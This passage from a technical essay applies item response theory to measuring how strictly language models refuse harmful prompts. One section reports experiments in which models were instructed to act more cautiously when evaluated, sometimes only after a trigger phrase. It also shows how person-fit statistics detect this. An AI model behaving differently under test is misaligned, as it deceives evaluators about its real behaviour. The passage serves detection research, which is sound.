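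Xiao and Cheng then compared each model's answers to original questions with its answers to paraphrases, because a model that has memorized the originals should do worse on the paraphrases. They checked the method on models that other researchers had deliberately trained on test questions. Those models did 18.7 percentage points better on the originals than on the paraphrases, after subtracting the same gap for a copy without that training. The subtraction matters because the paraphrases on one benchmark were harder, and even models that hadn't seen the test questions did about 21 points worse on them. The method failed to detect models that had also trained on the paraphrases, but testing them on a third set of newly written questions worked.

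Among 47 public models, rankings on original and paraphrased questions correlated at 0.997. Shared contamination leaves a ranking intact because it raises every model's score, but it can still distort comparisons over time. If every new model has trained on the old refusal prompts and no older model did, the new generation will look stricter, even though the ranking within it is correct. Evaluators can guard against this by keeping some anchor prompts private and testing paraphrases of the public ones.

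### Instructions to be cautious

A calibrated scale can also help detect a model that behaves differently during testing. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues simulated this with system prompts that told models they were under evaluation and should be as cautious as possible. The instructions asked for caution on every prompt, only in the harm category where the model was weakest, or only when a trigger phrase appeared. They were either plain, gave the model a persona, or offered it an incentive. The researchers tested the models on 196 ordinary requests from HarmBench.

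When the caution applied to every prompt, θ rose by a median of 1.69 logits. A check with 40 prompts, which compared the new θ with the model's earlier one, flagged 84% of these runs. Selective caution raised θ by only 0.24 to 0.35. To detect it, the researchers used a person-fit statistic called l_z. It starts from the log-likelihood of the answers,

ℓ = Σ [x log P + (1 − x) log(1 − P)],

and compares it with the value expected from a model that follows the fitted curves:

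l_z = (ℓ − E)/√V,

E = Σ [P log P + (1 − P) log(1 − P)],

V = Σ P(1 − P)[log(P/(1 − P))]².

Suppose the curves give a model a 90% chance of refusing each of ten severe prompts and a 10% chance of refusing each of ten mild ones. If it refuses nine severe prompts and one mild one, l_z is 0. l_z falls to −1.5 if it refuses eight severe and two mild, and to −3.0 if it refuses seven severe and three mild. The model refuses ten prompts in every case, so with equal discriminations its θ stays the same, and only l_z shows that the pattern is odd.

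Fonseca Rivera and colleagues flagged a run if l_z was −0.87 or lower, a cutoff that also flagged 10% of 171 models without the special instructions. As *Simplicity Above Elegance* (2026) explains, Tom Snijders showed in 2001 that l_z doesn't follow a standard normal distribution when θ is itself an estimate. Choosing θ to fit the answers makes them look more probable than they should, so a cutoff taken from real models is safer than −1.28, the 10% cutoff for a standard normal distribution. The table shows how many runs the statistic flagged.

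| When the model was cautious | Plain | Persona | Incentive | All runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| On every prompt | 2 of 11 | 2 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 35% |
| On its weakest category | 10 of 11 | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 90% |
| After a trigger phrase | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 97% |

Person fit is poor at detecting uniform caution because θ rises along with the refusals, and at the higher θ the curves predict the extra refusals. In a summary of the work, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues write that such a run "simply looked like a normal model with a different ability". The incentive instruction was an exception, perhaps because it made models much more cautious about some requests than about others. Both tests together caught 94% to 97% of runs for each kind of caution, although two tests also produce more false alarms than one.

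A false-alarm rate of 10% is high if manipulation is rare. If 5 runs in 100 were manipulated, a test that caught 90% of them would flag about 14 runs, and nine or ten of those would be false alarms. The true false-alarm rate for new models may be higher than 10% if the models used to set the cutoff also helped to calibrate the prompts, since the curves would fit those models unusually well. The researchers also warn that a model trained to hide its behavior would probably be harder to detect than one following a system prompt.

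### Whether the refusal rate would have caught the caution

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues say that none of their conclusions are "visible in raw pass rates", but they don't compare their tests with an alarm based on those rates. The claim is doubtful when a model becomes uniformly more cautious. If a model refuses 70% of a set of similar prompts with a = 1, a rise of 1.69 in θ would lift its refusal rate to 93%. On a 40-prompt test, refusals would rise from 28 to 37, which anyone with the earlier results for those prompts would notice. On a saturated test, the change would be hard to detect with either the rate or θ, since a model that already refused 98% of the prompts would rise only to 99.6%.

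Selective caution would be much harder to see in the overall rate. A rise of 0.3 in θ would take the same model from 70% to 76%, or about 12 extra refusals on 196 prompts, which could be mistaken for noise. Separate rates for each harm category would probably show caution limited to one category, because all the extra refusals would fall in that category. Comparing old and new answers prompt by prompt should also reveal the triggered caution.

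These simpler checks need a record of the model's past behavior, while person fit needs only the calibrated prompts and the new answers. This is its main advantage, especially for an outside auditor seeing a model for the first time. The check on θ also needs an earlier result, but that result can come from different prompts.

An auditor who has stored a model's earlier answers can check whether the model behind an endpoint has changed without using any scale. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues resent 500 prompts to 16 endpoints and matched each endpoint to the stored answers it agreed with most, which identified 13 of 14 distinct models. This method doesn't show whether the new model is stricter.

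### Ten languages on one scale

The MultiJail study by Zhang and colleagues treats languages as the groups in a DIF analysis. Each of the 61 model configurations answered every prompt ten times in each of the ten languages. For model m, prompt j and language L,

P(safe) = σ(a_j[(θ_m + δ_mL) − (b_j + γ_L + τ_jL)]).

Here θ is the model's safety in English, and δ is how much safer or less safe it is in another language. b is the prompt's difficulty in English, and γ is the extra difficulty of the other language as a whole. τ is the extra difficulty of one prompt in one language, which is its DIF. In English, δ, γ and τ are all zero.

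The data alone can't separate these terms, because adding 1 to γ for Swahili and subtracting 1 from every Swahili τ changes no prediction. The researchers therefore kept τ close to zero for 40 anchor prompts, chosen because their curves changed least between English and the other languages. For the other prompts, they used a prior that pulls most values of τ towards zero but allows a few large ones. A similar ambiguity remains between γ and δ, because a language that is harder for every model looks just like one in which every model is less safe, so only the priors determine how the effect is divided between the two.

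Purification had failed on these data because few prompts behaved alike in all ten languages, and no anchors were left after the researchers excluded prompts that were almost always or almost never answered safely. They chose 40 anchors instead, but a separate regression test found that an anchor's discrimination differed from its English value in three of the nine other languages on average, compared with 5.6 for the remaining candidates.

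Zhang and colleagues also tested their selection method on simulated data in which they knew which prompts had DIF. The table shows the share of the 40 chosen anchors that had DIF.

| Prompts with DIF | Half harder, half easier | All harder | Mix resembling the real data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 0.4% | 0.5% | 2.5% |
| 25% | 0.9% | 8% | 9% |
| 40% | 2% | 34% | 17% |
| 50% | 4% | 60% | 27% |

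When half the prompts became harder together, the method did worse than choosing anchors at random. A change shared by half the prompts looks like a property of the language, so the unchanged prompts begin to look like exceptions. The mix in the last column comes from the study's own estimates of τ, which depend on its anchors, so it can't fully confirm that the anchors are sound.

Of the 61 configurations, 22 were least safe in English, although earlier studies had generally found models less safe in languages with little training data. These were all 16 Grok configurations, all four DeepSeek configurations and two of the five Claude configurations. Counting only one configuration per model, 6 of 16 were least safe in English. The effect was largest in the versions of Grok without reasoning, which gave unsafe answers to 35.4% of the English prompts and 18.8% of the Bengali ones. Failure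 to understand Bengali explains very little of this difference, since correcting for it changed Grok's rates by less than a percentage point. A table of unsafe answers by language shows the same 22 configurations, so finding them didn't require an item response model.

The model is more useful for finding individual prompts that give unusual results. The largest values of τ were for a question about hot-wiring a car, which was mistranslated into Bengali as a question about warming one up. Models often answered the Bengali version, and the judge often marked the answers as unsafe. The Chinese version of another prompt changed drugging someone's drink to secretly drinking it. An evaluator who had used either prompt as an anchor would have mistaken a translation error for a change in safety. Such errors are rare, though, and translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ.

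The list of odd prompts also depends on the reference language. Zhang and colleagues replaced English with each of the other languages in turn, and any two of the resulting lists of the 100 largest gaps typically shared about 55 entries. The ranking of models by θ changed less, with an average correlation of 0.88.

### Predicting answers the model hasn't seen

Zhang and colleagues tested their model by having it predict hidden answers. They hid a random fifth of the answers, then one language at a time, then one model family at a time. The table gives the AUROC, where 0.5 is chance. The "lookup" predicts each answer from the average of the other models' answers to the same prompt in the same language.

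| Hidden data | Full model | Model without τ | Lookup | Each model's overall rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random fifth | 0.939 | 0.887 | 0.894 | 0.701 |
| One language | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.500 | 0.701 |
| One model family | 0.834 | 0.807 | 0.863 | 0.500 |

The full model predicted randomly hidden answers clearly better than the other models did, and most of its advantage came from τ. This was the easiest test, because the full model could still learn from the same configuration's other answers, and usually from other settings of the same language model.

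The result for hidden languages shows that prompts keep much of their relative difficulty across languages, but it is less impressive than it looks. The lookup fell to chance because it had no entries for the hidden language. A fairer baseline would have been each prompt's average in the other nine languages, perhaps adjusted for each model's overall rate, but the researchers did not include one.

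When a whole model family was hidden, the lookup, which uses a plain average, predicted better than the item response model. Without any answers from the family, the item response model can't estimate how strict the family's models are, and its prompt estimates were less accurate than the average. An evaluator can usually avoid this problem by first collecting a few answers from the new model. But if the aim is only to guess which prompts an untested model will fail on, these results suggest using the average.

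### Whether item parameters carry across languages

The multilingual model lets a prompt's difficulty vary by language but keeps its discrimination constant. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) provide evidence against constant discrimination, although they studied tests of ability rather than refusals. They fitted separate item response models for each language, using about 100 open models' answers to MGSM, a set of arithmetic problems in 11 languages, and to MMLU in seven languages.

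Under the 2PL, the average rank correlation between two languages was 0.48 for the difficulties of the arithmetic problems but only 0.10 for their discriminations. Noisy estimates can't fully explain the lower figure, because discriminations fitted to two separate halves of the models in the same language correlated at 0.61. How sharply a problem separates strong models from weak ones seems to depend heavily on its wording in each language.

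Difficulties also changed for many individual items. Dhar and colleagues used the quarter of items with the steadiest difficulty ranks as anchors and tested the others for DIF relative to English. On average, 48% of the tested arithmetic problems and 32% of the tested MMLU items showed significant DIF, though the MMLU figure was 69% in Swahili. Refusals could be more stable than this, because a model needs less command of a language to recognize a dangerous request than to solve a problem in it, or less stable, because laws and taboos differ between countries.

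The choice of response model affected how well short tests transferred between languages. Dhar and colleagues selected the most informative half of the MMLU items in one language and used them to rank new models in another. The median correlation with the full ranking was 0.88 when they used the Rasch model to select items and 0.78 when they used the 2PL. The two response models did about equally well on the arithmetic problems. An evaluator who wants to reuse an English refusal calibration in Swahili can therefore reasonably start with the English difficulties, but needs to re-estimate the discriminations from Swahili answers.

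## How many models, prompts and repeated answers are needed

A calibration depends on three sample sizes. The number of models determines how accurately the analyst can estimate each prompt's difficulty and discrimination. The number of prompts determines how accurately the evaluator can place one model on the resulting scale. The number of repeated answers determines how much random variation in single responses affects both estimates.

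In simulations by Takayama and Shimizu, the error in the item parameters fell with the square root of the number of respondents, and the error in θ fell with the square root of the number of items. Halving either error therefore takes four times as many respondents or items, respectively. Having many of one doesn't make up for having too few of the other. If 20 models answer 5,000 prompts, each prompt's discrimination is still estimated from only 20 answers.

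### Models for calibrating the prompts

The advice from human testing is to recruit hundreds of respondents. Weber, Becker and colleagues (2026), in *The stability of IRT parameters under several test equating conditions*, cite the usual recommendation of 500 people for the 2PL and 1,000 for the 3PL. *Psychometric evaluation of the 28-item coping orientation to problems experienced inventory*, a study of a questionnaire for parents, gives a lower minimum of 250 to 500 for two-parameter models.

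*Sample Size Requirements for Estimation of Item Parameters* (Jiang, Wang and Weiss, 2016) simulated graded answers using a version of the graded response model with several scales. It found that 500 respondents were enough in most cases, but tests of 240 items needed 1,000. In *A Monte Carlo simulation study of sample size requirements*, which used ten items with five answer categories, the typical error in discrimination fell from 0.243 with 500 respondents to 0.143 with 1,500. This is close to the 0.140 expected if error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of respondents.

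The refusal studies have far fewer respondents, and even the largest pool is below the lowest of these recommendations. Spagliardi and colleagues had 29 to 82 models per test set, Stewart and colleagues had 81, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues had 192.

The Rasch model needs fewer respondents than models that estimate a separate discrimination for each item. *Sample-Size Planning in Item-Response Theory* (Schroeders and Gnambs, 2024) recommends simulation for choosing the sample size in IRT studies, because the answer depends on the test design, the missing data and the parameters of interest. Its Example 1 uses simulation to find how many respondents are needed to estimate the difficulties with the precision the analyst wants, rather than giving a fixed minimum. The example has two versions of a test, each with 18 items, six of them shared.

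For a first estimate, the standard error of a Rasch difficulty is roughly

SE(b) = 1/√(Σ P(1 − P)),

where the sum runs over the models. The table applies this formula to a pool whose strictness follows a standard normal distribution.

| Models | SE of b, prompt that half the models refuse | SE of b, prompt that 93% refuse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 29 | 0.41 | 0.76 |
| 81 | 0.24 | 0.45 |
| 192 | 0.16 | 0.30 |
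| 500 | 0.10 | 0.18 |

With 29 models, an analyst can tell borderline prompts from flagrant ones but can't reliably order two borderline prompts half a unit apart. Severity estimates for flagrant prompts have larger errors because only a few lenient models give any information about those prompts.

Discriminations are harder to estimate. Weber and colleagues simulated tests with known parameters, linked three versions of each test through shared items, and compared the estimates with the true values.

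| Respondents | Correlation for discrimination | Correlation for difficulty | Correlation for θ | Typical error in discrimination |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25 | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.62 | 7.00 |
| 50 | 0.33 | 0.63 | 0.75 | 1.45 |
| 100 | 0.47 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.54 |
| 500 | 0.73 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.21 |
| 1,000 | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.17 |

With 100 respondents, the difficulty estimates are already usable, but the discrimination estimates are poor, with an error of 0.54 when the true values averaged 1.

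These correlations may be too pessimistic for refusals. The true discriminations in the simulation had a standard deviation of only 0.2, which made them hard to rank. The discriminations of refusal prompts vary about tenfold, so the most and least discriminating prompts should be easier to tell apart. The figures also average over the 2PL and the 3PL, and over tests with and without guessing. Guessing worsened all the results, and the typical error in discrimination was 1.79 with the 3PL against 0.75 with the 2PL. An evaluator with 100 models therefore has good reason to avoid estimating a floor for each prompt, as the 3PL does.

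Some rules of thumb also set a minimum number of respondents per item. The coping study mentions a minimum of ten, which would mean 2,960 models for the 296 HarmBench prompts. That seems too strict for refusals, because an analyst estimates each prompt's curve from the answers to that prompt, and adding prompts makes the estimates of the models' θ more precise. In simulations by Weber and colleagues, the correlation for discrimination rose from 0.47 with 20 items to 0.60 with 80, although the longer tests also had more shared items.

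### Why discriminations run away

Suppose ten models have θ values of ±0.2, ±0.5, ±0.8, ±1.1 and ±1.6, and the five stricter models refuse a prompt while the other five answer it. With b = 0, the probability of this pattern is 2% if a = 1, 21% if a = 3, 76% if a = 10 and over 99% if a = 30. Because the probability keeps rising with a, the maximum-likelihood estimate of a grows until the software stops.

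The prompt's true discrimination could easily be 1, even though it splits the models perfectly. Among 300 such prompts, six or seven would show this same split by luck, and others would split the models perfectly at a different point. With 20 models spread over the same values, the chance of this split falls to about 1 in 2,000. Larger pools of models rarely produce a perfect split, but they still produce splits cleaner than the true curve would usually give.

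*Estimability before accuracy*, a simulation study of classroom tests, measured how far discrimination estimates can exceed the true values, which were at most about 2. The largest estimate in a test averaged 5.77 with 40 examinees, 3.45 with 100 and 2.64 with 200. These averages cover only the runs that produced an admissible solution, which happened much less often with 40 examinees than with 200.

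Because an item's information depends on the square of its discrimination, an item with a true discrimination of 2 and a fitted value of 5.77 looks about eight times as informative as it is. A procedure that searches for informative prompts will favor those whose discrimination was overestimated by chance, and the standard error it reports will be too small.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues checked for this by splitting their models into two random halves and fitting the 2PL to each. They took the 25 prompts with the highest discrimination in one half and measured how much of that discrimination remained in the other, averaging over ten splits.

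| Test set | Discrimination kept, no priors | Discrimination kept, with priors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AdvBench | 28% | 68% |
| HarmBench | 38% | 76% |

A typical top prompt on AdvBench would provide only about 8% of the information that its fitted curve predicted (0.28²) without priors, and about 46% with them. Each half of the pool contained fewer than 100 models, so discriminations fitted to the whole pool should be somewhat more reliable.

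High retention doesn't prove that the estimates are accurate. A prior strong enough to make every discrimination equal would give 100% retention but no information about which prompts discriminate better. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues report that their priors left most of the discriminations unchanged, which suggests that the improvement came mainly from moderating the extreme values.

In the HarmBench fit by Stewart and colleagues, the one-dimensional 2PL predicted held-out answers worse than the Rasch model did (log-loss 0.470 against 0.330). This is probably not another case of estimating too many discriminations from too few models, because the 2PL also fitted the training answers much worse, which a shortage of models would not explain.

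An unlucky starting point is unlikely to explain the 2PL's poor fit on a common scale, because Stewart and colleagues kept the best of 20 random starts for each of five splits, and the five results differed very little. The same software fitted the 2PL well, with a log-loss of 0.293, once they removed the copyright prompts. When they instead gave direct, contextual and copyright prompts a scale each, the 2PL scored 0.258 and the Rasch model 0.263, although the 2PL again had 398 extra parameters. Forcing the copyright prompts onto a common scale therefore seems to have disrupted the estimation. The comparison with three scales is a better guide to sample size, and it shows that with 81 models and this software, separate discriminations improved the predictions only slightly.

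### Related models count for less

The recommendations from human testing assume that respondents are independent. Language models often share training data, a parent model or a refusal policy, so a new model's answers may largely repeat those of a model already in the pool.

Survey statisticians have the same problem when they interview several people in one household. If n models fall into groups of size m, and two models in a group have answers to a prompt that correlate at ρ after allowing for strictness, the pool is worth about

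n² / (n + ρ(Σm² − n))

independent models, where the sum runs over the groups.

Nobody has measured ρ for models from the same developer, but even a small value matters. The 192 models of Fonseca Rivera and colleagues come from 36 developers. If ρ were 0.1 within each developer, the pool would be equivalent to about 81 independent models, and if it were 0.2, to about 51.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found two catalogue entries whose answers matched each other more often than either entry's answers matched its own on a second run, so both entries probably led to the same model. Of the 41 pairs that their 40-item test couldn't separate, 24 were versions or sizes of a model from the same company. The pool also contains Llama Guard 4, a classifier that labels text as safe or unsafe and doesn't hold conversations. Five models appear twice in Stewart and colleagues' data with different settings,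 such as Claude Opus 4 with and without extended reasoning.

Temperature variants of the same model add the least information. The 61 configurations in the MultiJail study by Zhang and colleagues are 16 models at up to four sampling settings each. Differences between models accounted for 99.7% of the variation in θ, so the variants cover hardly any more of the scale than the 16 models. Variants of the same model agreed less closely on individual prompts, with a median kappa (agreement beyond chance) of 0.59. If ρ is roughly 0.6, the 61 configurations provide about as much information as 22 independent models.

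Keeping related models is sometimes better than removing them, because a second version of a model still adds some information and the analyst may want to compare the two versions. But standard errors should come from resampling whole model families, because resampling single models treats each variant as independent evidence. A simpler check is to leave out one developer's models at a time and see how much the estimated prompt difficulties change.

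### Prompts for locating one model

For J prompts with the same a and b, the earlier formula for the standard error of θ becomes

SE(θ) = 1/√(J·a²·P(1 − P)).

Suppose an evaluator uses 40 prompts with a = 1.5, all located at the model's threshold. P is one half, so the total information is 40 × 2.25 × 0.25 = 22.5 and the standard error is 0.21. The standard error of the difference between two runs is √2 times as large, so the two estimates must differ by about 1.96 × √2 × 0.21 = 0.58 for the difference to be significant at the 5% level. This is equivalent to the model going from 20 refusals to about 28.

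If the same prompts lie 3 units from the threshold, the model gives the more likely response 98.9% of the time. The total information falls to 0.98, the standard error rises to 1.01, and the two estimates must differ by 2.8. The evaluator would need about 920 prompts at this distance to match the 40 well-placed ones.

A true shift of 0.58 would reach significance only about half the time, because the measured difference is as likely to fall below the cutoff as above it. Detecting a shift four times out of five takes about twice as many prompts. The table gives the approximate number for each run, again with a = 1.5.

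| True shift in θ | At the threshold, detected half the time | At the threshold, detected 80% of the time | 3 units away, detected 80% of the time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 55 | 112 | 2,600 |
| 0.3 | 152 | 310 | 7,100 |
| 0.1 | 1,370 | 2,790 | 64,000 |

A few hundred well-placed prompts can detect a shift of 0.3, but most refusal sets cannot detect a shift of 0.1. Comparing two versions prompt by prompt can require fewer prompts if both answer the same ones and share most of their unusual responses to particular prompts.

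These calculations treat a and b as known. Independent errors in b largely average out. If each of the 40 difficulties has an error of 0.4, as with about 30 models under the Rasch model, together they add an error of only about 0.06 to θ. Overestimates of a are a bigger problem. If the evaluator picks prompts for their high fitted discriminations and the true values are only 68% as large, the true standard error is 0.31 instead of 0.21, and the smallest significant difference rises from 0.58 to 0.86. *Accounting for item calibration error in computerized adaptive testing* deals with this problem by refitting the items to thousands of resampled data sets to measure the uncertainty in each item's parameters before estimating θ.

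Fonseca Rivera and colleagues report that a 40-item test distinguished 99.5% of the 8,911 pairs among 134 models. They counted a pair as distinguished if at least one of eight test sets separated it, so each comparison could draw on up to 320 items. Most pairs also consisted of unrelated models that behaved very differently. The result therefore provides little evidence about whether 40 prompts can detect a modest change between two versions of one model.

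Checking for odd response patterns requires different prompts from estimating θ. Person fit depends on surprising answers, and an answer can only be surprising when the curve puts the probability of refusal close to 0 or 1. Prompts like these lie far from the threshold, where they add little to the estimate of θ. A test for both purposes should therefore include clearly harmful and clearly innocent prompts as well as borderline ones. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues cut their person-fit test from 196 prompts to 100, it still flagged all 11 models that had plain instructions to be cautious only in their weakest category.

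### Repeated answers to each prompt

At temperatures above zero, a model may refuse a prompt on one attempt and answer it on the next. Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment by Erik Larsen in which 18% to 28% of prompts drew both refusals and answers when the temperature or the random seed changed.

Zhang and colleagues chose to collect ten answers per prompt after simulating models that differed in only one property. They used principal component analysis to find the single combination of prompts that accounted for the most variation. This first component accounted for 24% of the variance with one answer per prompt, 73% with ten, and more than 85% with 30.

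A simple formula explains most of this rise. Let S be the variance due to real differences and E the variance due to luck in a single answer. With k answers per prompt, the real share is

S/(S + E/k).

A share of 24% at k = 1 means that E is about 3.2 times S, so the formula predicts 76% at k = 10 and 90% at k = 30. A low first component in single-answer data is therefore weak evidence against a common scale, because chance alone can produce it.

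Ten answers are not necessarily the best use of a budget. A model can have a lasting quirk on a prompt, such as a habit of refusing anything about locks, and repeating the prompt will only reproduce it. Suppose these quirks shift the location of each prompt by about 0.5 units for that model. With a = 1.5 and prompts at the threshold, the error in θ is roughly

√((0.25 + 1.78/k)/J).

| Prompts, J | Answers per prompt, k | Total answers | Error in θ |
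| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40 | 1 | 40 | 0.23 |
| 40 | 10 | 400 | 0.10 |
| 400 | 1 | 400 | 0.07 |

Repeating the 40 prompts can't reduce the error below 0.08, no matter how many times the evaluator does it. Adding new prompts is therefore better for estimating θ if the evaluator has a supply of them. Repeats make more sense when good prompts are scarce, or when writing and reviewing a prompt costs much more than running it.

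Repeated answers are also the only way to measure how often a model fails on an individual prompt. A model that gives bomb-making instructions in 5% of attempts will pass a single trial 95% of the time and will pass ten in a row 60% of the time. It takes 45 trials to have a 90% chance of seeing at least one failure. At temperature zero, the model mostly repeats itself, so extra runs mainly measure noise from the endpoint and the judge.

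Repeated answers don't add models to the calibration. Wang, Yu and Zhang's scale for harmful prompts uses 360 answers per prompt, but they come from only nine models. If the answers came from independent respondents, the standard error of a prompt's difficulty could be as low as 0.11. The jackknife, which estimates uncertainty by leaving out one model at a time, gives a standard error of about 0.34. Removing one model typically shifts a difficulty by 0.12, and the jackknife multiplies that shift by √8. The scale is therefore precise for those nine models but much less informative about where a tenth would place the same prompts.

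### Remedies for a small pool

Adding a prior is the easiest remedy. In the example with ten models and a perfect split, suppose the logarithm of a follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5. This subtracts 2(ln a)² from the log-likelihood, and the estimate settles at about 1.7 instead of growing forever. However, a narrow prior also lowers the estimates for prompts that really do have high discrimination. Hierarchical models reduce the guesswork in choosing a prior by estimating the center and spread of the discriminations from all the items together. König, Spoden and Frey (2022), in *Robustness of the performance of the optimized hierarchical two-parameter logistic IRT model*, tested a version designed for small samples under several choices of the remaining priors. An evaluator can run a similar check by refitting with a wider and a narrower prior and seeing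 whether the same prompts remain the most informative.

The Rasch model goes further and gives every prompt the same discrimination. This loses some information, since refusal prompts differ in discrimination, but the small gain from the 2PL with 81 models suggests that the loss is often minor. With fewer than about 100 independent models, the Rasch model or a 2PL with strong priors is the sensible default. The 2PL is more attractive if the evaluator wants an adaptive test, because the choice of prompts depends on the discrimination a.

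Using answer probabilities removes the randomness of sampling a single response, much as a very large number of repeats would. The gain with real models is probably smaller than Takayama and Shimizu found, because their simulated models had no individual strengths or weaknesses on particular items. Some items are uninformative however much data the analyst has, and these should be removed from the test. In Takayama and Shimizu's analysis of more than 6,500 model entries, for example, 121 of the 270 high school mathematics questions had a fitted discrimination of zero.

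System prompts can create additional respondents. Romero and colleagues recommend using them to shift a model across seven levels of a tendency, from −3 to +3. Varying caution in the same way would turn 16 models into 112 respondents and fill parts of the scale where no ordinary model lies. These respondents are far from independent, so with ρ again at 0.6, they would provide about as much information as 24 independent models.

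The larger doubt is whether a model instructed to be cautious refuses the same prompts as one its developer trained to be strict. Experiments by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues offer some evidence on this. Instructions to be cautious on every prompt raised θ by as much as 3.94, yet person fit flagged few of these runs unless the instructions offered an incentive. Most models that were not offered an incentive therefore refused in a fairly ordinary pattern. An evaluator could use person fit to screen artificial respondents before adding them to a calibration.

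An evaluator can predict a prompt's difficulty from its text without collecting new answers. In *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict the difficulty of benchmark questions from their content, and used the predictions to generate questions at a chosen difficulty. This could help an evaluator studying refusals add prompts near a model's threshold when there are too few.

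Under the Rasch model, for a prompt in the middle of the scale, a predicted difficulty provides as much information as the answers of about five models if it is typically wrong by 1 unit, and about 19 models if it is typically wrong by 0.5. Predictions can therefore add a lot to a pool of 16 models but little to a pool of 192. The analyst can combine them with real answers by using each prediction as the center of the prior for that prompt's b.

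A predictor trained on models' refusals also learns those models' mistakes. It would probably rate the earlier laboratory question with a hidden danger as mild. Specialists would still have to check the generated prompts for dangers that neither the predictor nor the calibrating models detect.

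## Whether refusals lie on one scale

The item response models in most refusal studies assume unidimensionality, which means that one property of each language model, its strictness (θ), accounts for the association between its refusals. But a language model could be strict about weapons and lenient about drugs. A single number can't describe such a model, even if a larger sample makes the estimate of θ more precise.

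A single scale can account for differences between topics if all models share them. If every model refuses weapons requests more readily than drug requests, for example, the weapons prompts get a lower difficulty. The single-scale assumption fails when the gap between topics varies from model to model. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) tested multimodal assistants on six types of harm. Gemini-3-flash's rate of unsafe responses was 28.2 percentage points below its overall rate for physical harm and 17.2 points above it for psychological harm. Muse Spark 1.2 had a much lower overall rate but was also unusually vulnerable to psychological harm. Because the models share this weakness, it may only mean that the psychological harm prompts are harder. The results for sexual and societal harm are better evidence against a single scale, because some models did better than their own average and others did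 worse, although these differences were small.

### A blend of two thresholds

Suppose a test contains drug prompts and weapons prompts, all with severity s = 0 and discrimination a = 2. The old version of a model has a refusal threshold of 0 in both domains. The new version has a threshold of 1 for drugs and still 0 for weapons, so it refuses 12% of the drug prompts and 50% of the weapons prompts. The table shows the results of fitting a single threshold to two different mixes of these prompts.

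| Mix of 100 prompts | Refusal rate, old | Refusal rate, new | Apparent rise in threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80 drugs, 20 weapons | 50% | 20% | 0.71 |
| 20 drugs, 80 weapons | 50% | 42% | 0.15 |

With the first mix, the evaluator would report that the model had become much more lenient in general and would expect it to refuse only 20% of weapons prompts, even though its behavior on weapons hasn't changed. With the second mix, the evaluator might not notice that the model had changed.

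When the thresholds in different domains are fairly close, the fitted threshold is roughly their weighted average:

t ≈ Σ I_d·t_d / Σ I_d,

where t_d is the threshold in domain d and I_d is the total information from that domain's prompts. Prompts far from the model's threshold carry very little weight. Eighty flagrant weapons prompts like the earlier bomb request (s = 4) provide about a tenth as much information as one drug prompt at the threshold. A test made up mostly of such weapons prompts could therefore produce a θ that describes almost nothing but drugs.

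Calibration can worsen an imbalance between topics. If most of the informative prompts concern drugs, the fitted θ will mainly measure how strict a model is about drugs. Weapons prompts will then separate the models less sharply along that scale, so they will get lower discriminations and even less weight in estimating θ.

A strong correlation between domains makes a single θ safer for ranking models, but not necessarily for comparing versions of the same model. The correlation describes the models in the pool, and a developer can still retrain a model on drug requests alone and create a gap between domains that few existing models have.

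### Four checks

Several checks start from the correlations between prompts, which show whether models that refuse one prompt also tend to refuse another. Researchers use factor analysis to look for a small number of underlying factors that could produce these correlations. The eigenvalues of the correlation matrix measure how much variation each successive factor accounts for. If one factor dominates, the first eigenvalue is much larger than the second. A common rule is to accept a single scale when their ratio is above 3.

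This rule is lenient. Take a large test with equal numbers of drug and weapons prompts, each equally closely related to strictness in its own domain. If strictness about drugs and strictness about weapons correlate at r across models, the ratio of the two eigenvalues is close to

(1 + r)/(1 − r).

A correlation of 0.5 is enough to give a ratio of 3, even though the test measures two things. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) similarly warns that a high average correlation between items can hide several dimensions.

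Parallel analysis, which John Horn proposed in 1965, is a stricter test for a single scale. It keeps each factor whose eigenvalue is higher than 95% of the eigenvalues in the same position from random datasets of the same size. This can detect a small additional factor, but it tends to find too many when there are far more prompts than models. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues applied a version of it to 5,055 prompts and 134 models, they found 22 factors, which they treated only as an upper limit.

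Yen's Q3 examines what remains after the analyst has fitted one scale. For each pair of prompts j and k, it is the correlation across models between the two residuals:

Q3 = corr(x_j − P_j, x_k − P_k),

where x is the scored answer and P is the fitted chance of refusal. If strictness explains all the association between the prompts, this should be close to zero. *Cross-cultural adaptation and validation of a Moroccan Arabic version*, a study of a nicotine dependence questionnaire, uses the usual cutoff of 0.20 for flagging a pair. A high value may mean that both items measure something unintended, or that one answer influences the other. *Rasch analysis for development and reduction of Symptom Questionnaire for Visual Dysfunctions* instead flags pairs that exceed the average Q3 by 0.20, because no single cutoff suits every test.

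Such cutoffs need a reasonable number of respondents. With 16 independent models, more than a fifth of item pairs would exceed 0.20 by chance, compared with about 1% for 134 models. On the capability benchmark HellaSwag, *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* found that 1% of pairs exceeded 0.20, probably because those items shared a template or topic.

The analyst can also hide some answers, fit models with different numbers of scales to the rest, and see which model predicts the hidden answers best. Extra scales always improve the fit to the answers used in estimation, but they improve predictions only if they capture a pattern that recurs in the hidden answers. The usual measure of prediction error is log-loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the fitted model gave the answer that occurred.

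### The case for one scale

Zhang and colleagues conclude that safety is mainly unidimensional. On MultiJail, the first eigenvalue was 7.37 times the second. Models that responded safely to one category generally responded safely to the others. On a second multilingual set, XSafety, the ratio was 3.31, which the researchers call borderline.

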